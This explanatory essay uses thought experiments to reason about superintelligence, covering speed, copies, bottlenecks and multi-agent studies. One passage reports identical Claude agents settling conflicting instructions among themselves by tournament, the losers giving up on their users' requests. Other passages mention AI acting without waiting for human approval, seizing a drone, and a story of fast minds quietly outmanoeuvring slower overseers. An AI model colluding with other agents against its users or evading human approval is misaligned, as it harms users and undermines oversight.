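# Imagining oneself as a superintelligence: a method for reasoning about what it could do

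## What an intuition pump is, and how one is built for superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. Nobody has built one, so people can only reason indirectly about what it could do. A common way is to imagine being that mind. A person imagines thinking a thousand times faster, or working with a thousand copies of themselves, and asks what they could get done. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use stories like this to explain their views and to argue for them.

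Such stories are thought experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes as devices of the imagination for investigating the nature of things. More specifically, they are what the American philosopher Daniel Dennett named "intuition pumps", thought experiments built to draw out an intuitive answer. The name and the test Dennett adopted for telling good intuition pumps from bad ones both come from a dispute about whether computers can understand language.

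### Dennett's term and Searle's room

By the late 1970s, some AI researchers believed that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories people give it. Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that could answer questions about a story set in a restaurant, even when the story left out the answers. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, and in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he proposed testing any theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked the way the theory describes.

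Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which he doesn't know are questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the rules as a program does only what he does, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

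A common objection, the "systems reply", is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system (man, rules and scratch paper) does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand a word of Chinese.

The journal printed Searle's article with more than two dozen commentaries. One of them, Dennett (1980), *The milk of human intentionality*, called the room an intuition pump: "a device for provoking a family of intuitions" through variations on one basic thought experiment. In the passage, which *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reprints, Dennett wrote that such a device is typically used to persuade or teach rather than to discover anything, so it suits someone who believes they already have the truth. He added that he loved using intuition pumps himself, but he complained that Searle's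 story misled readers and then relied on the intuitions it had produced. In Brockman (1996), *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett later admitted that his first use of the term was "derogatory" and that he had meant the room was not a proper argument.

Dennett defended intuition pumps at full length in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. He denied that he had ever wanted to dismiss such stories as a class, and said that only a few are deceptive. If a well-made pump produces a reliable intuition, it keeps people from a tempting mistake. If the intuition still seems doubtful, people can go back to the story and look for the assumption that is wrong.

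How far Dennett had changed his mind is less clear. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, quote the old sentence about discovery from the 2013 book. They think Dennett undersold the device, because a pump that draws on science can change how people apply a concept, and they count this as discovery. For superintelligence, the stricter view of 1980 is the safer starting point. A story about being a very fast mind contains no observation of one, so whatever it teaches has to come from what the reader already knows about people, machines and the world.

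### Turning the knobs

The test came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who edited the anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) with Dennett. Hofstadter advised treating a thought experiment as a device with many settings and changing them one at a time to see whether it still produces the same intuition. Dennett calls this "turning the knobs". If changing a seemingly irrelevant detail makes the intuition disappear, that detail was probably producing it.

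Hofstadter and Dennett's reflections on *Minds, Brains and Programs* list five knobs for the Chinese Room: the material of the simulation, how finely it copies the brain, its physical size, the kind of worker (they call him a "demon") who carries out the steps, and how fast he works.

Speed is one detail we can change. In Searle's version the man performs perhaps one operation every few seconds, and Hofstadter and Dennett joke that the answers would arrive at a rate of one per century, with luck. That is too slow to seem like a conversation. If the man worked fast enough to give each answer after an ordinary pause, the symbols and the rules would be the same, and he would still report that he understands nothing. But the person at the door would now be chatting with someone, and it would be much less obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

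Philosophers disagree about how much speed matters to thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a comparison that the psychologist Steven Pinker borrowed from Paul and Patricia Churchland. A person who waves a magnet by hand sees no light, even though light consists of electromagnetic waves, because the hand moves too slowly. Pinker thinks that Searle slowed thought down in the same way, until people no longer recognise it. Dennett had argued in 1987 that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot fend for itself. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, disagreed in 1989 and concluded that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking. If Maudlin is right, speed affects what people are willing to call understanding without changing the understanding itself.

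Searle did not give way either. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett objected that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" makes the program sound small, and proposed the Library of Congress with its staff instead. Searle answered that size was irrelevant, since a library has no more means of attaching meaning to the symbols than the man has. This answer is fair as far as it goes. Turning a knob can show that a story owed its force to a detail, but the conclusion may have other support, and Searle thought his did. Accordingly, Dennett claimed in 2013 only that the room fails to prove that a program could never understand. Whether the programs of Schank's day understood anything is a separate matter.

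### Superintelligence and its three forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in almost every area, from science to wisdom and dealing with others. The definition leaves open how it is built. Other definitions set a higher bar. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires a system that outperforms human experts taken together. The choice matters when imagining such a mind, because outperforming the best living physicist takes much less ability than outperforming the whole physics profession.

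Bostrom later treated wisdom as separate from capability. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a huge, well-coordinated organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but gets a few of the largest questions wrong and collapses. He would count it as a superintelligence if it were capable enough. He concludes that very capable systems need not be good or reliably wise.

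The same book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. *Collective superintelligence*, an online wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's condition that their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any current system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to the definition that *Quality superintelligence*, also by Pablo and Leo, takes from the book. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares improvements in intelligence to improvements in a baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

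Each form suits different tasks. A collective does well when people can split the work into parts and do them at the same time, and badly when each step depends on the one before. Bostrom calls the tasks a form can do as it stands its "direct reach". He argues that all three forms have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time create the others.

Some forms of superintelligence are much easier to imagine than others. Everyone has some experience of having more time or more colleagues, so a person can imagine greater speed or number by increasing those amounts. Quality is harder to imagine, and Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals. He thinks that a quality superintelligence, and perhaps a speed superintelligence, might solve some problems that a loosely organised collective could not, but he can describe these problems only in general terms, as having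 many interlocking parts that nobody can solve and check one at a time. Someone who tries to imagine solving such a problem cannot predict the moves a smarter agent would make, even though they can predict that it would reach its goal. AI theorists call this Vingean uncertainty.

### The steps of the method

People who imagine themselves as a superintelligence seldom write down what they are doing. Written out, it has five steps:

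1. Take a mind that you can simulate, which in practice means your own.
2. Change one feature of it, such as its speed.
3. Place it in a definite situation, with stated resources, information and opponents.
4. Ask what you would do there, and whether it would work.
5. Carry the answer over to the machine.

Suppose a lawyer receives a 400-page contract and the other side wants a signature within the hour. We then change the lawyer's speed so that they think nearly nine thousand times faster, which gives them a year of thinking time in that hour. Presumably they would read every clause several times, work out how the clauses interact, and find the ones that hurt the client. So an AI with a lawyer's skill and that speed would find them too.

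The second step is to make only one change, because after several it is hard to tell which one affected the answer. In the debate about Searle's room, for example, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, and a tiny, very fast demon who runs about her brain and passes them on. Searle accepted that her neurons still had the right powers, though he denied that the man and his papers had them. But Haugeland's version differs from the original on all five knobs in Hofstadter and Dennett's list, so Searle's different answer gives no evidence about speed alone or size alone.

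The third step needs the most care, because whatever the storyteller leaves out stays the same in the story, often without anyone noticing. The lawyer's story works because everything the lawyer needs is on the desk. If the contract refers to an annex the other side has not sent, the year of thinking does not make it arrive sooner. A step that faster thinking does not shorten is called a bottleneck.

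### The lower-bound argument

The fifth step, from the person to the machine, is an inference, and it has premises:

1. In situation S, I could do X.
2. The AI is at least as able as I am in everything that X needs.
3. The AI's situation is like S in everything that matters for X.

Therefore the AI could do X.

This argument sets a lower bound on what the AI could do, but no upper bound. If I can't think of any way to do X, it doesn't follow that the AI can't do X, since it may be better than I am at thinking of ways.

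We also can't infer from the argument what the AI would want. The lawyer looks for harmful clauses to protect a client, but an AI that could find them might have no interest in looking, or might be working for the other side. Anyone who imagines being confined or ignored will also imagine resenting it, and can easily attribute that resentment to the machine along with the ability, although none of the premises supports this.

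Each premise can fail. People may be wrong about what they could do in S, especially when S is far from anything they have lived through. In his answer to the systems reply, for example, Searle supposed that he could simply memorise the program. Hofstadter and Dennett objected that it would fill millions or even billions of pages, while people struggle to memorise a written paragraph. The lawyer's year raises a similar doubt, since few people have spent a year alone with one document and nobody knows how well they would be reading it by the tenth month.

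The premise about ability looks safe for a superintelligence, because it almost follows from the definition. But a mind can surpass humans in nearly all kinds of thinking and still lack the kind that X requires. The definition also covers only thinking, and X may require physical action. The premise is much weaker for an AI that is strong in only some fields. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's reminder that bats, calculators and chess programs already beat humans at particular tasks, but none of them could take over the full range of a human's work.

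A person who imagines being the AI tends to imagine it in a human's situation, able to open a bank account or sign a lease, with no one reading its thoughts. But an AI runs on hardware that belongs to somebody else, who may record everything it does and may be able to switch it off. An AI can also have advantages over a person, such as being able to copy itself if it has the access. So the argument is strongest when X mostly requires thinking and the materials are at hand, as with the contract, and it gets weaker as X depends more on what other people allow.

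### Three kinds of pump

The stories differ in who plays the superintelligence. In first-person projection, the reader plays it alone, with some feature changed. Searle's room has the same form, although he used it to ask what a computer understands, not what it could do. First-person projection fits the lower-bound argument most directly because the "I" in the premises is the person imagining.

In a role reversal, humanity or a group of humans takes the superintelligence's place and faces slower or duller beings. The best-known example is "That Alien Message", a story about how much such a group could work out from little evidence. The argument has the same form, with "we" in place of "I", but its premise is about what a whole society could do, which is harder to check by introspection. Readers are also on the stronger side, and some of the story's effect may come from that rather than from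 any premise.

To use an analogy from history or from animals, the reader considers a case in which one party was far more capable than another, such as humans and dogs, and expects something similar with a superintelligence. This doesn't require simulating anyone. Bostrom suggests that even the most celebrated philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do philosophy at all. Such an analogy starts from something real and can hint at a gap far above the minimum that projection gives. But it doesn't identify any particular feat that the AI could perform, and it is only as good as the likeness between the cases, which needs a separate argument.

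### From Vinge to the present

The method is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by keepers who think far more slowly than they do. He also saw that the exercise is limited, because a mind that is better in kind than a human one differs from a mind that only runs faster, and he doubted that speeding up a dog would ever produce human insight.

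Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who became a prominent voice on AI risk, wrote about faster and better minds in essays from 1996 onwards and published the story "That Alien Message" in 2008. A year later, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as Bostrom's later book, described the advantages of machines without using a story. Machines could run faster and might have better designs, and each new copy would start with all its predecessors' knowledge. Bostrom thought the design advantages were harder to predict than those in speed and memory, and possibly more important.

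After the 2014 book, the method also became an exercise for study groups. *Superintelligence 5* invites its readers to consider what the world would be like if people could make cheap, perfect copies of one another, skills included. For a firmer basis, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from research on how human experts make decisions and develop their skills. It acknowledges real limits to prediction but concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence.

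Even so, writers still use these stories. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin the chapters of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with parables. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was turning at least two knobs at once, the number of minds and their talent.

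## Imagining yourself with more time and more copies

Speed is the easiest feature to change, and Yudkowsky has used a factor of a million. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would get a subjective year of thinking about every 31 seconds. During a ten-minute phone call, it would have nineteen years to work out what to say.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested a way to show people what such a difference might look like. He plays them a slow-motion film, shot as a train pulls into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. Then he asks them to imagine AI systems around the world that decide and act ten million times faster than we do, so that one calendar year gives them ten million years. Humans would seem to them about as lively as plants. Critch has found this more persuasive in conversation than a single detailed story about an AI disaster.

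### Where the ratio of ten million comes from

Critch's figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons. A computer chip runs at roughly 1 gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, and a neuron can fire roughly a hundred times a second, so the chip's rate is about ten million times higher.

The figure for the brain is uncertain. One of Critch's readers put the fastest neurons at about 1,000 firings a second and the median neuron at about one, which would make the ratio anywhere from a million to a billion. Another pointed out that the brain locates sounds by timing differences of a few microseconds, so the firing rate doesn't fully capture how neurons use timing.

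A bigger problem is that a chip needs a great many clock cycles to do anything a person would recognise as thinking. One reader noted that modern hardware can barely run the best programs for detecting objects in video at 60 frames a second, and those programs are usually much smaller than the AI systems people worry about.

Heat also limits how fast a brain could run. A human brain uses about 20 watts. At the same efficiency, a brain running ten million times faster would need 200 megawatts, as much as a large data centre, and would have to shed all of it as heat. A hundredfold speed-up would need only two kilowatts, about as much as a kettle.

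The film slows events by far less than a factor of ten million. One reader doubted that it slows them even a hundredfold and looked up the frame rates. It seems to have been filmed at 1,300 frames a second and played back at 50, which is a 26-fold slowdown. The train's braking fits this better, since the train would have stopped in 4.6 seconds if the slowdown is 26-fold, and in an implausible 1.2 seconds if it is a hundredfold.

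So Critch asks people to imagine a speed ratio of ten million, nearly 400,000 times larger than the ratio of 26 they have just watched. This helps his argument more than it hurts it, because the people on the platform still look almost like statues at 26. The intuition therefore doesn't depend on the disputed figure. One reader who thought ten million far too high said that the argument mostly still worked at a hundred.

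A hundred is also the top of the range that Dario Amodei gives for real systems in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes a powerful AI that can take in information and act at "roughly 10–100x human speed". People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it silently at about 240. Ten to a hundred times the speaking rate would be 25 to 250 words a second. Language models have a larger advantage in reading than in writing, because they write one piece of text at a time but can process a long document largely in parallel.

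The million-fold mind is therefore ten thousand times faster than the fast end of Amodei's range. Even a hundredfold speedup is large. Another of Critch's readers compared it to a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side gets only four days for every year the other side gets. But no speedup improves the quality of the thinking, as Vinge illustrated with the example of a dog that thinks very fast.

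### Bottlenecks

The main objection to speed stories is that most tasks involve more than thinking. A mind that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for a culture to grow, a part to arrive or an official to sign. It would experience the ten seconds an official takes to sign as almost four months.

A short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose a task takes one unit of time, and thinking makes up a share *f* of it. If the thinking goes *s* times faster, it now takes *f*/*s*. The remaining 1 − *f* takes as long as before. So:

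total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The reasoning goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If thinking makes up 90% of a task (*f* = 0.9) and becomes a million times faster (*s* = 1,000,000), the whole task goes about 10 times faster, because the other tenth takes as long as before. If thinking makes up 99% of the task (*f* = 0.99), the whole task goes about 100 times faster.

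| Speed of thinking (*s*) | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.9 | *f* = 0.99 | *f* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | 999 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The bottom two rows are almost the same, so for tasks like these it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky's million or Critch's ten million is right. When thinking makes up nine tenths of a task, even dropping from a million to a hundred reduces the total speed-up by less than a tenth. The share of thinking, *f*, matters much more, and the person telling the story usually doesn't mention it. In the example of the lawyer with the contract, *f* is close to 1.

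*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, expects the share to vary by field. It predicts the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. It expects AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper bases this estimate on the growth of research effort, not on Amdahl's formula, but the formula gives a similar result, a tenfold speed-up, when thinking is very fast and *f* is 0.9.

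Drug development shows how small the overall speedup from faster thinking can be. A new drug commonly takes more than ten years to reach patients, and human trials take up more than half of that. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, no matter who designs it. Suppose a drug needs twelve years, eight of them in trials. If a fast mind eliminated the other four years, the drug would still take eight, so it would arrive only 1.5 times as fast.

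Besides nature and slow human decisions, the databases an agent relies on can also be a bottleneck. Anthropic compares the databases biologists use to an Italian hill town, where a powerful car doesn't help if the streets are too narrow. If an agent takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, everything it concludes afterwards may be invalid, and thinking faster won't fix the error.

Machines have physical limits as well. If an AI took over a military drone, it could choose targets faster than a human operator, but the drone would fly no faster. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so moving a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the energy.

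### What a fast mind could do about bottlenecks

The formula treats *f* as fixed, but a mind with a lot of time to think can change how it does the task. It can spend a subjective year deciding which experiment to run, and skip the ten that a busier researcher would have tried first. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If better thinking beforehand raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many approved drugs, although each trial would take as long as before.

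A fast mind can also run many experiments at once. If it runs *p* of them in parallel, and none depends on the result of another, the slow part of the task shrinks from 1 − *f* to (1 − *f*)/*p*. With *f* at 0.9 and ten parallel experiments, the total speed-up rises from about 10 to about 100, but the experiments take ten times as much equipment.

Protein design provides some evidence for both replies. In August 2026 Anthropic published work in which its Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked in the laboratory, and that 14 of the 15 targets got at least one working binder. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of designs succeeded, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. At the usual rate, 1,320 laboratory tests would have found 132 to 198 binders.

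Claude also saved a lot of time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, protein engineers have typically needed months for each target, while Claude in one mode had a 48-hour session. For that session it had up to 12,500 hours of processor time, equivalent to about 260 powerful chips running throughout. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* adds that Claude used existing design tools and followed a protocol of roughly 16,000 words. So the better results can't all be due to faster or better thinking, and people still had to test the designs in a laboratory. I think this is good evidence that an AI can get more out of each experiment, but weak evidence about how much more.

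When the bottleneck is a human decision, another way around it is for the AI to act without waiting. One of Critch's readers observed that an AI that can avoid waiting for people has an advantage over one that can't, and so do people who let their AI systems decide more for them. The bottleneck therefore depends partly on policy. If a company requires a person to approve every action, *f* stays low, but the company has a reason to drop the requirement when its competitors do.

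*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reverses the story to show what this would mean for people. It imagines that technology changed from 1925 to 2025 just as it did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People would have had to make the same decisions about nuclear weapons with far less time to understand them. The paper also imagines every event happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. These versions need no assumptions about what it is like to be an AI, because the reader imagines being a human with too little time.

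### Counting the copies

An AI can also benefit from having many copies of itself. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one could use the same computing power to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky estimated how many in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which is about AI that is only as capable as humans.

He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel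 of the US armed forces.

The answer depends on both assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, so using her estimate for that alone would cut the number of copies to 30 million. But he says that using all her central assumptions would raise the number, because training would then take much more computing. One reader asked whether the developer would own the computers or rent them, since a company that had spent its whole budget on training would have nothing left to run the copies. The reply was that a developer with twice the resources needed for training could train the system and then run a huge number of copies.

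The number of copies would grow over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of copies by 25 every year.

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" has fewer copies that think faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that the resources used for training could run millions of copies, in line with the computing clusters projected for about 2027. A million copies at a hundred times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as a hundred million people, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software the copies work with, may respond too slowly for them to use all of this speed.

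A data centre full of copies has no managers, division of labour or ways of settling disputes until somebody sets them up, even though the phrase suggests a country's organisation as well as its size.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Each of them would get 27 years of working time in a day. A contributor to MIRI's text objected that Amodei's version conveniently stops at the country of geniuses, when such a country could go on to build something smarter than itself.

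MIRI's picture is sound as a lower-bound argument for pure thinking, such as finding a proof, but it doesn't give the same minimum for getting things done. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that must run one after another, thinking ten thousand times faster makes the project only about ten times faster. More scientists can run other experiments in the meantime, but they can't make these finish sooner.

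### What 950 agents found in 21 hours

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that lets us check such stories against a real case. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, which is about 20,000 agent-hours. That equals about ten years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. If each agent also worked ten times faster than a person, it would equal about a hundred years of work.

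Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme system that Claude agents found. Its repeats resemble those of CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, which scientists first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. Anthropic says its scientists gave the agents only high-level direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one of the agents spotted the repeats by eye.

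The researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre then claimed that his unpublished doctoral work in Copenhagen had already described the pattern, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He called it "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

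The dispute matters for the method as well as for who gets the credit. If the agents really had only general directions, they found something that only one other group seems to have noticed, through ten working years of reading done in under a day. If somebody pointed them towards the right place, the number of agents explains less of the result.

Either way, this was a good task for copies because each agent could read a different part of the data without waiting for the others, and only one of them had to notice something odd. Copies may help less with the next step, which is to find out what the enzymes do. Nobody yet knew in early October, and 950 agents reading the same databases may not be able to tell without experiments.

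### Would copies of you cooperate?

Many tasks require the copies to work together, so one copy happening to read the right thing isn't enough. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that the AI systems in his essay coordinate, and he says only briefly how they might, for example by emailing one another. People who imagine copies of themselves tend to assume this too. The copies would want what you want, and you would presumably trust them.

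But nobody has worked with copies of themselves, and people struggle to imagine a mind that does many things at once. Yudkowsky (2006) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold stories about Uncomp or answered questions about them, they often gave it human limits, such as being in only one place or doing only one thing at a time. They did this even more strongly with stories about God.

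Several copies of one AI model are the closest thing to copies of a person that anyone can test. One difficulty is that identical minds with the same information tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one that could handle six jobs a round and one that could handle two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger one. The ten it turned away then all went to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups.

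In another version, the larger server had failed, and the agents learned that it was working again. Nine jobs were left, and the two servers together could have completed eight of them. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the recovered server, which completed six jobs, while the other stood idle. A single agent that switched would have been certain to get its job done, instead of having a two-in-three chance. With two other models, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, and the agents spread out and completed more jobs.

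The same researchers found a similar problem on simulated roads in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). When they warned 50 agents that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

These agents couldn't talk to each other, and each one on the servers was trying to finish only its own job. The copies that people imagine have a common goal and can divide up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that, comparing one Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split the task into eight parts and assigned them to the programmers, who had no direct contact with one another.

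One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while sending one home cost $500. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28, which would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. So the test measured which goal the agents gave up, and teams that missed more cases generally saved more money.

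Teams and single agents often chose differently. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not have larger gaps on every task. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

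Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the sepsis gap comes from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. On average across the models, the single agent scored 24 percentage points higher than the team, but only about 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for these behaviours. This statistical association doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and on the news task they explained it consistently for only one model.

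Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer on the sepsis task that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The best results came from putting one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The study covers only Claude models, but it gives a reason to doubt that a team of copies would decide as one copy would, even though every copy starts with the same values.

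Copies may also end up working for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios in which several users' agents had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. It compared teams with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone.

Teams did worse than the coordinators in all four settings tested. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinators achieved 64% of the best possible result, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't achieved 7%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

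Direct messages between agents did not always help. At the clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without direct messages (81%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared notes about the patients. In group bookings and food orders, an agent often placed the order before reading a message that a teammate had already sent. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts, 73% succeeded if the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5% if the agent just tried again.

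Teams of coding agents have had similar trouble. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents more than 600 collaborative tasks, and the agents' success rate was 30% lower when they worked together than when they worked alone.

Large groups of AI agents may still be able to cooperate. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together for its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous math problem. They also cite earlier simulations in which teams of agents ran consulting and software firms more effectively than single agents, though with less regard for safety and ethics.

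Newer models also seem to be better at it, though not always in ways their users would like. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a test of three identical Claude agents with conflicting instructions. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), each agent had its own virtual machine, and all three worked on the same program on a fourth. Copies of Mythos 5 eventually realised that the others weren't hostile, and they held a tournament to see whose version performed best. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. A user who had imagined three loyal assistants would not have expected this deal, but someone who imagined being one of the copies might well have made it.

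The failures in these studies don't set an upper limit on what copies could do, because a few simple changes removed many of them. In the shared-budget scenarios, adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved Claude teams of every size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator. With sixteen agents, the largest team size in that setting, a leader still helped but didn't reliably bring the team up to the single coordinator's level.

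## "That Alien Message": how much can be worked out from little evidence

More speed and more copies let a mind think more about what it already knows. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how much a mind can work out from very little evidence. In the story, humanity receives about half a megabyte of data from an unknown source and has ten years to study it before any more arrives.

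Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941) is a forerunner of this role reversal. In it, a scientist breeds tiny creatures that live and think much faster than people do, and sets them problems to solve. Yudkowsky puts readers among the fast thinkers, rather than having them watch from outside as Sturgeon does.

### One bit a second

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change. Every second, one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the changes reach Earth in perfect order. Each change therefore carries one bit, a choice between two possibilities.

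People soon notice that the bits come in groups of 32. The second group differs from the first in only 7 places, and the third differs from the second in 9, whereas unrelated groups would differ in about 16. After four and a half hours, at bit 16,385, the message starts to repeat approximately. Since 16,384 is 32 × 512, the groups seem to form rows of 512. This suggests a picture, though not an ordinary flat one, because neighbouring groups are more alike within a row than within a column.

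The stars stop after 256 rows. The whole frame contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits and has taken about seven weeks to arrive.

After years of work, the researchers have two main theories. One is that the frame is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The students arrive at the same two theories and can't improve on them.

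Ten years after the first frame, a second one begins, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton theory. The objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, so physicists start looking for laws of motion. The third frame, another ten years later, shows how the motion is changing, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their theories. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Five frames come to about 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes. Over the ages that follow, the humans come to understand the slow beings behind the message and quietly gain the advantage over them.

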